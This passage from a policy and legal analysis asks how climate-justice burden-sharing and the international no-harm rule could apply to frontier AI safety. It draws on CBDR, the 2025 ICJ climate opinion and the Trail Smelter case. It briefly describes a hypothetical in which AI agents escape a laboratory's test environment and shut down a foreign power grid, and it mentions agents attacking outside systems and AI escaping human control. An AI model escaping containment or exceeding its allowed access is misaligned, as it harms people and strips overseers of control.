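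Caney answers the first worry by comparing the options. When the contributors cannot pay, the rich can pay, the poor can pay, or everyone can leave the victims to cope. Each option burdens people who did not cause the problem, so their lack of fault is no reason to choose one option over another. The rich have the weakest complaint because they can bear the burden without giving up anything important.

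He therefore combines the rules. Those who contributed to the harm pay first. Those able to pay then cover what he calls the Remainder, which is harm from past generations' emissions, from natural climate change, and from emissions that poor people need for a decent life. Among those able to pay, he asks more of people whose wealth came from heavy emissions than of people whose wealth did not, because the first group cannot claim to have acquired its wealth fairly.

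This combination is the most defensible position here, and most of it applies to AI. It also explains why a rich country that builds no frontier AI, such as Norway, might still owe something. Norway did not create the danger, but it can help more easily than Malawi can.

### From Rio to Paris

Diplomats never chose between contribution and ability as the rule for dividing responsibility. According to *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026), common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) first appeared in Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. In that principle, developed countries accept a responsibility based both on their contribution, described as "the pressures their societies place on the global environment", and on their ability, meaning the technology and money they have.

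The Rio Declaration was not legally binding, but the climate convention of the same year was, and negotiators worded it more carefully. Article 3 says that states should protect the climate in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities and "respective capabilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. It does not mention those countries' larger contribution to the problem. The preamble says that most emissions came from developed countries, but the drafters deliberately avoided linking this to responsibility. The United States also proposed several amendments to stop the principle from becoming binding or becoming part of general international law.

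The convention applied the principle by listing the developed countries in its Annex I and counting every other country as developing. The list roughly matched the OECD's membership at the time, and countries put themselves on it. Being listed did not depend on a test of income or emissions, so a country could grow rich without joining. Kyoto's binding targets followed the same division.

China's growth made this arrangement very hard to defend. Caney cites a Dutch government agency's estimate that in 2006 China emitted 6,220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the United States 5,801 million. The world's largest emitter now had no target under Kyoto. China could reasonably reply that it emitted 4.7 tonnes per person, compared with 19.3 in the United States, and that many of its people were still poor. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so no agreement could succeed without China,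 but a fair agreement also had to take into account its poverty and lower emissions per person. The lists had no category for a country that was both a very large emitter and fairly poor.

Developed countries insisted that the next agreement drop the lists, while the largest emitters among the developing countries wanted to keep them. The text that launched the new talks in 2011 did not mention CBDR. Negotiators restored the principle in 2014, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China, and added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". China and India could say that these words changed nothing, and the United States could say that they allowed a country's category to change over time.

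The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept this wording but dropped the lists. Each state now sets its own emission target and explains why it considers the target "fair and ambitious". Rajamani calls this self-differentiation and describes the indicators states choose as largely self-serving. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, notes that the climate agreements have never listed the benchmarks for a fair share, and that no mechanism reviews whether each state's contribution is fair. Every five years, governments assess only their collective progress.

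Neither a fixed list of developer states nor duties that states set for themselves would suit AI safety very well. The list would soon be out of date, and self-set duties would let each state decide how carefully to inspect its own companies. Self-set duties are the more dangerous choice because other countries cannot make up for a missed safety test the way they can make up for one country's weak emission target by cutting more themselves.

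### The Court's reading in 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is an authoritative reading of the law, but it does not bind states as a judgment would. Rajamani, who acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case, thinks the Court settled two old arguments about common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and avoided several others.

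First, the Court said that states should share the burdens equitably, taking into account their historical and current contributions to emissions as well as their present capabilities and circumstances. This was a bold reading, because the climate treaties do not refer to historical responsibility. The phrase appears once in governments' decisions under those treaties, in a 2010 text. Mexico presented that text as a final offer in the last hours of a conference, and the Court did not rely on it.

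Second, the Court said that a state's status as developed or developing can change. It described a spectrum, with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and states that have progressed a great deal since 1992 in between. Some of these now emit heavily and have the means to act. Judge Xue objected that this middle group, which she put at 110 states, had no basis in the treaties and no clear criteria. Rajamani replies that the treaties never had clear criteria for any group.

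The opinion gives an exposed state less help than it might hope for. The Court did not say whether vulnerability is a reason to treat states differently. It said that CBDR creates no new obligations and only guides how lawyers interpret existing ones. It did not include the polluter pays principle among its guiding principles. Vice-President Sebutinde thought that CBDR should have led to additional obligations for developed countries. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland put more weight on capability and warned that CBDR is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

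The Court also applied CBDR only to environmental law, so a government cannot simply cite the opinion against an AI developer. But it can borrow the reasoning, especially the idea that duties change as a country's situation changes. An opponent will probably point out that when the Court discussed the duty to prevent harm, it relied mainly on capability and said little about past contributions.

### Dividing a $100 billion bill

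Suppose governments agree to raise $100 billion to inspect frontier AI and prepare for emergencies, and must divide the cost among the United States, China and the rest of the world. They could use computing power as a proxy for contribution, AI companies' revenue for benefit, and GDP for ability to pay. The GDP shares below are close to the real ones at market exchange rates, but the computing and revenue shares are round numbers invented for the example.

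| Rule | Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor pays | AI computing power | $75 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The beneficiary pays | AI revenue | $65 billion | $12 billion | $23 billion |
| The able pay | GDP | $26 billion | $17 billion | $57 billion |

The ranking of who pays most changes with each measure. By computing power, the United States pays the most and the rest of the world the least. By revenue, China pays the least. By GDP, the rest of the world pays more than the United States and China together. With these numbers, China's bill hardly changes, while the highest American bill is almost three times the lowest. The United States would therefore have good reason to argue for GDP, and most other countries for computing power or revenue.

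An exposed state should be careful with the GDP rule. If it produces 0.1% of the world's output and has no AI industry, it owes nothing under the first two rules but $100 million under the third. Shue's guaranteed minimum would fix this by exempting the poorest states. If the exempt states produce 15% of world GDP, the United States would owe about $31 billion, China $20 billion and the other paying states $49 billion. If China is also exempt, because it was a developing country under the climate convention, the United States would owe $38 billion and the other paying states $62 billion. Rich countries without an AI industry would lose the most from China's exemption.

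Each measure can also be disputed. Computing power leaves out how carefully a company works. A company that takes in billions in revenue but spends even more can say that it has not benefited yet. Even GDP depends on the method used to calculate it. China's economy is larger than that of the United States after adjusting for local prices, so China would owe more under that method.

The measure chosen can matter as much as the rule. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was nearly 12 times that in China. If the two countries split their joint $90 billion from the first row in proportion to that investment, the United States would pay about $83 billion and China about $7 billion. China would welcome that measure, and the United States would object that it leaves out Chinese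 state funding.

### Past emissions and future systems

Carbon dioxide from a power station that closed decades ago can still be warming the planet, so a bill for today's warming has to include it. An AI model switched off in 2022 has no such lasting effect. The disasters that people fear most would come from systems that nobody has built yet, and a state's past share of AI development is a fairly weak guide to who will build them.

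Some past conduct in AI has lasting effects. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. Published weights are the closest thing in AI to carbon in the atmosphere, and a claimant could reasonably count them toward a state's responsibility. Past research also made today's systems possible, and early leaders may have started a race that pushes their rivals to cut corners. These effects are very hard to measure, and the same research produced useful tools and better safety methods.

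For AI, then, the contributor rule should be based mostly on what developers are doing now. By accepting this, an exposed state gives up some of the moral force of a historical grievance, but it also avoids the two objections that cause the most trouble in climate ethics, because the people building frontier AI are alive and can hardly plead ignorance after the UN panel's warnings. The choice of start year, which can change a climate bill enormously, would also matter much less.

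A few people could still honestly plead ignorance. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, gives the example of drivers who bought a car because it had passed an emissions test, not knowing that the manufacturer had cheated. A government that approved an AI system after a developer falsified the safety results would be in a similar position. But it could use this excuse only if it had seriously tried to check, which gives developer states a reason to set up proper inspections.

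A rule about present conduct also gives a better incentive, because a developer state can lower its bill by tightening its safety tests this year, whereas no country can reduce its emissions from 1900. Since no disaster has happened, the rule supports a modest charge at first. A state that allows a dangerous activity should pay for the inspections the activity requires. If a disaster happens, everything the developer did beforehand becomes past conduct, and Shue's first rule applies to it in full.

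### States that are catching up

Poorer states have lighter duties in climate politics partly because some of their emissions meet basic needs. *The unavoidability of justice and order in international climate politics* credits Shue with distinguishing these subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. A family that burns fuel to cook has a better excuse for its emissions than one that flies abroad for a weekend.

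Even in climate ethics, some philosophers think this leniency can go too far. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight objects that Caney's combined rule does not distinguish emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid, and that it requires very little of the poor, even where they created the costs themselves.

This objection is much stronger for AI. Suppose people in State C earn a quarter of what Americans earn, and a company there builds a system as capable as the best American one. Under a list like Annex I, State C would be a developing country with no binding safety duties, even though its system would be just as dangerous as the American one, and perhaps more so if the company skipped tests to catch up. China is the obvious real case, since it counted as developing under the climate convention and now builds frontier AI. The United States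 would hardly accept inspections that its main rival could avoid, and China's neighbours would have little reason to want China exempted either.

The best solution is to separate the duty from its cost. Any state that hosts frontier development should have to allow inspections, however poor it is, and richer states can help pay for them. This fits Shue's guaranteed minimum, since he expects people without the essentials to cooperate but says they should not bear the cost. It also fits the Court's view that a state's position can change as it develops.

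Knight's distinction helps decide where lighter duties make sense. No country needs to build a frontier model to feed its people, so frontier development is closer to a luxury. A rural health service that uses an older, weaker model to read X-rays has a much better case for simpler rules.

A latecomer could fairly complain that the leaders grew rich without any inspections and now want to make entry more expensive for others. Applying the same duties to the leaders from today does not fully answer this, because they keep the money they have already made. Under the beneficiary rule, the leading states could use those gains to pay for latecomers' safety testing, so that latecomers would meet the same standards without paying more than the leaders did.

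### The World Internet Conference proposal

The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, has made one of the few direct proposals to apply differentiated responsibilities to AI safety. Its 2025 report came from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with many contributors from Chinese companies and institutes. The report names two models: the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and the World Trade Organization's special treatment for developing countries.

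It starts from the complaint that developing countries face heavy compliance costs under AI rules they did little to shape. Citing a UN report, it says that only 7 of the UN's 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives the report counts, and that 118 took part in none.

The World Internet Conference would vary states' duties by their level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which seems to mean how well they can regulate. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models. These criteria all concern what a state can do and leave out past contribution and benefit, so the proposal keeps only the half of Rio's Principle 7 that deals with capacity.

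The criteria can also conflict. China has very high technological capacity but a much lower income per person than the United States, and the report does not say which should count for more. It sets no thresholds and does not say who would decide. China could therefore accept the proposal and still argue for lighter duties than the United States, although the sentence about leading developers would make that argument harder to defend for frontier models.

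The governance criterion also gives governments a reason to keep their regulators weak, since states with weak regulators would owe less, much as the ability rule can discourage a country from saving. It would reduce the duties of states that build frontier AI without a competent regulator, which are the states others should worry about. The report warns of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in any one country could become a risk for the whole world. It also proposes helping latecomers leap ahead through shared technology and special development funds. Preventing regulatory gaps and helping latecomers advance are compatible only if safety duties grow as quickly as a country's technical ability. A state with weak governance should therefore receive more help and more inspection rather than fewer duties.

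The most useful part of the proposal for an exposed state is its brief statement that "affected parties" should be able to exercise supervisory rights over frontier AI. The report does not define who is affected or what they could supervise. An exposed state could argue that the term covers any state that a serious AI failure could harm, and cite the statement to support its demand for developers' safety records.

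## Finding a legal duty not to endanger other countries

A developer state may agree that it ought to carry more of the burden and still do nothing, unless the law obliges it to act. No treaty yet sets safety duties for frontier AI that an exposed state could enforce. The claimant therefore has to rely on customary international law, the rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law binds them to. A full claim under the no-harm rule has five elements:

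1. Control: the activity takes place on a state's territory, or somewhere else under its jurisdiction or control.
2. Foreseeable risk: the state knew, or could have found out, that the activity might do significant harm in another country.
3. Failure of due diligence: the state did less to prevent the harm than it reasonably could have.
4. Causation: that failure led to the harm.
5. Consequence: the state has to end the breach, make sure it does not happen again or repair the damage.

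### A smelter seven miles from the border

The rule goes back to a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to let three arbitrators decide the dispute, and their decisions appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

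Control and risk were easy to show. A private company owned the smelter, but it was in Canada, and Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 agreement. Canada had also agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, so it could not easily claim that it hadn't foreseen more. InforMEA, a UN-backed collection of environmental law, records that the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for the years 1932 to 1937.

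The arbitrators ruled that a state may not use its land, or let anyone else use it, in a way that seriously injures another state through fumes, if the evidence is clear and convincing. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct without finding that Canadian officials had been careless, so due diligence played almost no part in the decision. The test of care came later. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

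The arbitrators did recognise a limit to this duty when they described a Swiss case in which the canton of Solothurn complained about a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau. The court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume after improvements, although some danger remained. It said that Solothurn went too far in demanding the end of all danger, and that ranges near the border did not need more precautions than ranges elsewhere. An exposed state's demand for zero risk from AI would probably fail too.

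To determine causation, the arbitrators toured the valley, heard weeks of evidence and took advice from two scientists. They wanted strong proof. In one American precedent they followed, New York had lost its case over pollution in New York Bay because equally reliable experts disagreed about what New Jersey's plans would do to the water.

The arbitrators ordered payment for past harm and controls to prevent future harm. During a trial period from 1938 to 1940, the two scientists studied the fumes and directed how the smelter operated. The arbitrators found that the smelter did no damage in the three years before October 1940, but they still ordered lasting controls because it could do damage again without them. They refused to reimburse the United States for its investigations because the 1935 agreement did not clearly provide for this. An exposed state that agrees to arbitrate over AI should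 make sure the agreement covers the cost of investigations, because tracing a failure inside a foreign laboratory would be expensive.

### Permission, assessment, notice and consultation

The Trail arbitrators set up controls after the damage. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, later worked out what a state should do beforehand. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) has 19 articles, and the core of them is a procedure for the state where the dangerous activity takes place:

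1. Authorisation: nobody may start the activity, or make a major change to it, without the state's permission. Activities already under way need permission too.
2. Impact assessment: the state bases its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad.
3. Notice: if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state notifies the countries likely to suffer it and sends them the technical information. It then waits up to six months for their reply before it decides.
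4. Consultation: any of the states can ask for talks. They look for a solution that balances their interests, including the benefits of the activity and the cost of prevention.

If the talks fail, the state may go ahead, as long as it takes the other countries' interests into account. The International Law Commission (2001) said in a draft of its commentary that affected states have no right to veto the activity.

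An exposed state may find the article on cases where nobody has notified it more useful. If it has reasonable grounds to think that an activity abroad endangers it, it can send a documented request for an assessment and information. A state that refuses has to give documented reasons and, if asked, hold talks. During those talks, the exposed state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a pause in the activity for a reasonable period. A small country could send such a request about a frontier AI laboratory now, without going to court or finding an ally.

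The articles cover risks of significant harm to people, property or the environment, including a low probability of disastrous harm, but only where activities cause the harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission decided against listing dangerous activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make the list out of date. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to its security or to protecting industrial secrets. A developer state would claim both exceptions for a frontier model, but it would still have to cooperate in good faith and share as much as it could.

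In 2006 the International Law Commission added principles on who should bear the loss if harm occurs anyway. Under these principles, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator of the activity and without proof that the operator was at fault. The principles have the same scope as the 2001 articles and apply only where states have agreed on nothing more specific. They don't affect claims against a state that failed in its duty to prevent the harm.

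Neither text is a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on both, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly merely "took note" of them. Parts of the 2001 procedure have firmer support. The ICJ has treated impact assessment as a requirement of general international law, and it accepts that a state sometimes has to notify and consult others. Nothing comparable supports the six-month wait, so a claimant should present it as good practice.

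### Two courts on climate change

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on climate change in 2024. It concerned greenhouse gases as pollution of the sea, but the ICJ later applied several of its statements to the climate as a whole. Under the opinion, whether a risk is significant depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A state must have laws, procedures and enforcement to regulate the activity that creates the risk, and must check that they work. States with greater means have to do more.

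The ICJ's opinion followed on 23 July 2025, and the full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history.

The Court held that customary international law obliges all states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and to cooperate in good faith. It rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct harm, such as fumes blowing across a border, and not a global process to which every country contributes. These duties exist alongside the climate treaties. A state that fully complies with the treaties probably meets most of its customary duties, while a state outside them has to show that its policies meet those duties. This is encouraging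 for AI because a state cannot escape customary law by declining to sign a treaty.

The Court found that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies on its territory, not for everything those companies do. That failure can be an omission, so a government that passes no law at all may be in breach.

States also disagreed about causation. Some said that nobody could prove it for climate change because there are so many emitters, and others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions. A claimant has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful conduct and the damage. In a climate case, the claimant has to show that climate change caused a given event or trend, and then show how much of the damage comes from a particular state. Science can often establish the first link. An injured state can claim against one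 responsible state without claiming against all the others.

The Court said that a state can break the law without causing any harm, and that it must then end the breach and may have to guarantee that it won't recur. The state owes compensation only if the breach caused damage. If the amount is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a single overall sum based on the evidence and on fairness. The Court also said that the climate treaties' arrangements for loss and damage do not replace these ordinary rules. Because states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states, even an uninjured state can demand that a breach end, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

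An advisory opinion contains no order that anyone could enforce. This one does not find any particular state responsible or set an amount of compensation, and the Court left open when each state's obligations began. A state that wants a binding judgment would have to sue another state, and both must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so a state suing either one would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over that particular dispute.

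The opinion gained political weight on 20 May 2026, when the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming it. According to UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026), 141 states voted for the resolution, 8 voted against and 28 abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that large emitters had pressed for a weaker text.

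IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* reports that the resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". Like the opinion, the resolution does not bind states. But customary law depends partly on what states believe the law to be, and Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) treats the vote as evidence of that belief. The same reasoning helps the United States, because its vote is evidence that it does not share the belief.

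### Mines, hackers and harm outside the environment

The 2025 opinion concerns the environment, and most of the harm people fear from AI is not environmental. A developer state could accept the opinion and still argue that it does not apply to software.

The claimant's best answer is the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Three years earlier, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The Court cites the case as one of the sources of the duty to prevent environmental harm, even though the case did not concern the environment.

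The history of the rule also supports a broad reading. The Trail arbitrators relied on a general duty to protect other states from injurious acts by private people, and illustrated it with the Swiss case about bullets. In 2025 the ICJ took part of its account of due diligence from a genocide case, and it cited the 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran when it discussed the duty to regulate private actors. If judges can apply a standard of care from cases about embassies and genocide to carbon dioxide emissions, they can probably apply it to AI.

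A developer state would reply that a standard of care applies only where there is an underlying duty. Iran had a treaty duty to protect diplomats, and Serbia had one to prevent genocide. The duty in Corfu Channel requires knowledge and a violation of another state's rights, and it is unclear whether an accident with a computer system violates such rights.

Governments have had the same argument about hacking. Suppose criminals attack foreign hospitals from servers in a state that knows about the attacks and does nothing. The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber law by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concluded that the general duty already obliges that state to act. The Netherlands agrees. The United Kingdom and Israel have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule for cyberspace. One reason for doubt is that UN experts listed a similar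 commitment as a voluntary norm in 2015.

The claim is therefore strongest where AI does physical damage. An AI laboratory whose system helps someone release a virus raises much the same legal problem as a careless chemical plant. A cyberattack that cuts power to hospitals also has physical consequences, although the developer state would dispute that the rule applies. An attack that only corrupts bank records is harder to fit within the Commission's articles. Jobs lost to cheaper AI almost certainly fall outside the rule, since ordinary competition between countries also destroys jobs.

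### Risks that experts disagree about

The ICJ called the risk of climate change "indisputably established" and gave this as a reason for a stringent standard of care. The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI is disputed. A developer state could point out that some serious experts put it close to zero, and that the Trail Smelter arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence.

But the arbitrators were describing the proof needed to establish an injury. A duty to prevent harm would be useless if it began only after someone could prove the harm. The ICJ said in 2025 that the duty applies when there is a risk of harm, even if none has occurred yet, and that states should not put off prevention because the science is uncertain. It also quoted a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining by the law of the sea tribunal, which said that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible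 indications of potential risks".

The law also allows severity to make up for low probability. An activity with a 50% chance of killing 200 people abroad and one with a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000 both have an expected death toll of 100. No court uses this calculation as a test, but it shows why the Commission included unlikely disasters, and why a government cannot dismiss a disaster just because it is improbable.

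Another old dispute is over how much a state has to know about a risk to be accountable for it. Pemmaraju recalls that a 1989 draft of the articles would have held a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. A later draft presumed such knowledge, and developing countries objected. They had in mind the gas leak at Bhopal, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant and India had little means of checking the danger. Today's large developer states are in a much stronger position than India was, because they can order their own companies to hand over test results. The ICJ also says that states must actively look for the information they need to assess a risk.

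A developer state probably has a duty to investigate, assess the danger and warn others even when the probability of harm is disputed, but a disputed probability is much weaker support for a ban. The duty also depends on which risk is at issue. After the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a developer state can hardly claim that it could not foresee agents under test attacking an outside computer system. It could still dispute in good faith whether an AI system will permanently escape human control.

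### A laboratory that its state licenses or leaves alone

Suppose a private laboratory in State A is testing AI agents. The agents escape the test environment and shut down part of State B's power grid for three days. Patients die, factories lose equipment, and State B estimates the damage at $300 million.

State A has control if the laboratory is on its territory. Control is harder to assign if the company has its head office in State A but runs the agents in a data centre in State D. The Commission's commentary gives priority to the state with the territory when jurisdictions compete, which points to State D. That may be unfair, as at Bhopal, because State D may know very little about what runs on the machines. But the commentary also requires states with concurrent jurisdiction to each comply with the duty to prevent harm, and to do so jointly where appropriate. State B should therefore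 send its complaint to both states, and explain to State A that it could have inspected the company on its own territory.

Due diligence depends on what State A did before the accident.

| What State A did | State B's argument | State A's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| It left the laboratory alone | It failed to regulate an activity that it knew could harm other countries | No customary rule requires states to regulate AI |
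| It licensed the laboratory without assessing the danger abroad | It approved a risk that it had not examined | No reliable method of assessment existed |
| It licensed and inspected the laboratory and enforced the conditions | The conditions were plainly inadequate | Due diligence does not guarantee that nothing goes wrong |

State B's case is easiest if State A did nothing, since the ICJ has said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate. If State A issued a licence, that can help State A by showing that it took the danger seriously, or help State B by showing that State A knew about the danger and could have refused the licence.

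Causation would be the hardest element to prove. Everyone knows which laboratory the agents came from, but State B also has to link the damage to State A's failure to regulate that laboratory. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. If a proper inspection would have had only a 30% chance of catching the flaw in State A's laboratory, State B could win a declaration that State A broke the law but receive none of the $300 million. A direct claim against the company may then be worth more, if State A's courts are open to it. Under the Commission's articles, a state should not discriminate against foreign victims in access to its courts.

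What would have counted as enough care? If a court transferred the climate standard to AI, it would probably expect the following from a rich developer state:

- a law that allows officials to inspect a laboratory and halt its work, with enough trained staff to use it;
- an assessment of possible harm abroad before a company trains or releases a much more capable system;
- the use of safety measures that already exist, such as cutting agents off from the internet during dangerous tests;
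- notice to other countries of serious risks, and an immediate warning in an emergency.

The ICJ said that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires. Voluntary AI safety standards could therefore acquire some legal force, because a state that ignores what its own leading companies do would have trouble showing that it acted reasonably. States with greater means must also take more care, which is one way the law reflects common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). A poor state that hosts a frontier laboratory would have a lighter burden, but no general exemption.

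The notice requirement needs to be adapted somewhat for AI. The smelter at Trail endangered one neighbour, while a frontier model could endanger almost every country. A six-month wait would also be very long in an industry that releases new systems every few months. A developer state could reasonably notify a UN body instead of every government, and agree on a shorter period.

The developer state also has some good arguments about the level of care. The ICJ accepts that the cost of a technology can limit what is reasonable, and the Commission's balance of interests includes the activity's social and economic benefits and the standards that the complaining state applies at home. In another case that the Trail arbitrators discussed, Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a river partly because Missouri did the same. An exposed state that lets its own banks and power companies run AI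 agents without safeguards would be open to the same argument, so it should require safeguards at home before it complains.

### Putting the question to the Court

An exposed state can find out whether the no-harm rule covers AI without waiting for an accident. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists earlier requests on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, Kosovo's declaration of independence and climate change. Vanuatu led the climate request, drafting the text with other countries and holding informal consultations with the wider UN membership, according to Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the obligations of States*. The Assembly adopted the request by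 consensus on 29 March 2023.

Consensus helps, but a request can succeed without it. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court about the legality of nuclear weapons, although most nuclear powers were opposed. The Court's 1996 answer did not outlaw the weapons in all circumstances, but it said that the duty to respect the environment extends to areas beyond any state's control. In 2025 the Court relied on that sentence to apply the no-harm rule to the climate. A disappointing answer about AI could also prove useful later.

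No state appears to have proposed a request about AI as of October 2026. The Assembly has been able to agree on the subject in general terms. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) describes its adoption by consensus of an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States would be much less likely to support a question about its own legal duties.

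A request about AI could follow the climate request, which asked what obligations states have and what follows if they breach them. It could ask what states must do to prevent AI systems under their jurisdiction or control from causing serious harm to other states, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. It should mention harm to people and property, because a question limited to the environment would leave undecided whether the duty covers such harm, which is the most important point. It should not ask the Court how dangerous AI is, because the UN's AI panel has only just begun its work, whereas on climate change the judges could rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate scientists.

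Exposed states have two good reasons to hesitate before seeking an opinion from the Court. The Court might say that no customary rule yet covers harm from AI, which would damage a claim that these states can now argue. It might also answer too late. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to delivery, and at the pace the UN panel reports, the complexity of the tasks that AI systems can do would double four to seven times in that period. The Assembly can ask for speed, as it did in a request that the International Court of Justice (2024) received in December 2024, which called for an opinion "on a priority basis and with the utmost urgency". Given these risks, an exposed state should start asking for assessments and safety information now, and use any refusals as evidence that the Court needs to clarify the law.

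## Building a coalition: what small island states did and what it won them

Before a state can ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) about AI, or propose a treaty, it needs other states to vote with it. Small island states faced the same problem with climate change and responded by acting as one group. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) dates from 1990 and has 39 members, according to its *Small Island Developing States Leaders Urge the World to Put the Ocean*. The members had little money and almost no emissions to bargain with, yet they won a temperature goal, a treaty article on loss and damage, a fund and a court opinion. These gains took between six and 31 years, and large emitters attached a condition to nearly all of them.

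### How the alliance works

For most of its history AOSIS has had no charter, regular budget or secretariat. The country that holds the chair does much of the work from its UN mission in New York. Its members together have less than 1% of the world's population, but 37 of them belong to the UN (the Cook Islands and Niue do not), which gives them nearly a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly.

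Votes matter less in the climate talks, where governments decide by consensus. The main benefit of a bloc there is sharing the work. Dozens of meetings run at the same time, and a delegation of three people cannot follow them all, so AOSIS members divide the meetings among themselves, and one diplomat speaks for everyone. The islands also won a reserved seat on the small committee of governments that runs the annual climate conference.

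AOSIS usually joins a larger group before adding its own points. In a February statement on development finance, AOSIS (2026) aligned itself with the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, and then gave views "specific to small island developing states". It also keeps its demands narrow. In June, during talks on a UN declaration about sea level rise, AOSIS (2026) urged other governments to leave wider climate disputes out of the text because those disputes could cause the declaration to fail.

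Few islands could afford their own specialists, so they relied on outside ones. From the early 1990s the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a group of lawyers in London, drafted proposals for AOSIS and sat on island delegations. This let the islands propose their own wording early. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted, for AOSIS, the first draft of a protocol to the climate convention. It would have made industrialised countries cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, three years later, set those countries a target of about 5% across several gases by 2012, and the United States never ratified it. But a government that did not write its own position may struggle to defend it once the lawyers leave.

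The islands relied on the science of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so island diplomats could quote sentences that the other side had already agreed to.

### The campaign for 1.5 degrees

Around 2008, most governments that accepted any limit on warming favoured 2 degrees Celsius. The Alliance of Small Island States concluded that 2 degrees would leave its lowest members uninhabitable and began to demand 1.5. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, more than 100 countries supported the lower figure under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Tuvalu also called for a new binding agreement that would cover large developing countries, and China and India opposed it. The leaders who wrote the final accord chose 2 degrees but agreed to consider 1.5 in a review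 by 2015.

That review probably helped the islands more than anything else in the accord. From 2013 to 2015 scientists answered delegates' questions in public sessions, and the resulting report advised governments to treat 2 degrees as a line to defend rather than a safe level. By then Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, was quietly assembling what became the High Ambition Coalition. It brought together islands, the European Union and poor countries in Africa, and the United States joined publicly in the last week of the Paris conference.

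The Paris Agreement of December 2015 commits states to hold warming well below 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. To get the 1.5-degree goal included, the islands accepted the phrase "pursue efforts" instead of a duty to reach it. This wording is hard to violate because a state can almost always claim to have pursued efforts. Each state also sets its own emission target.

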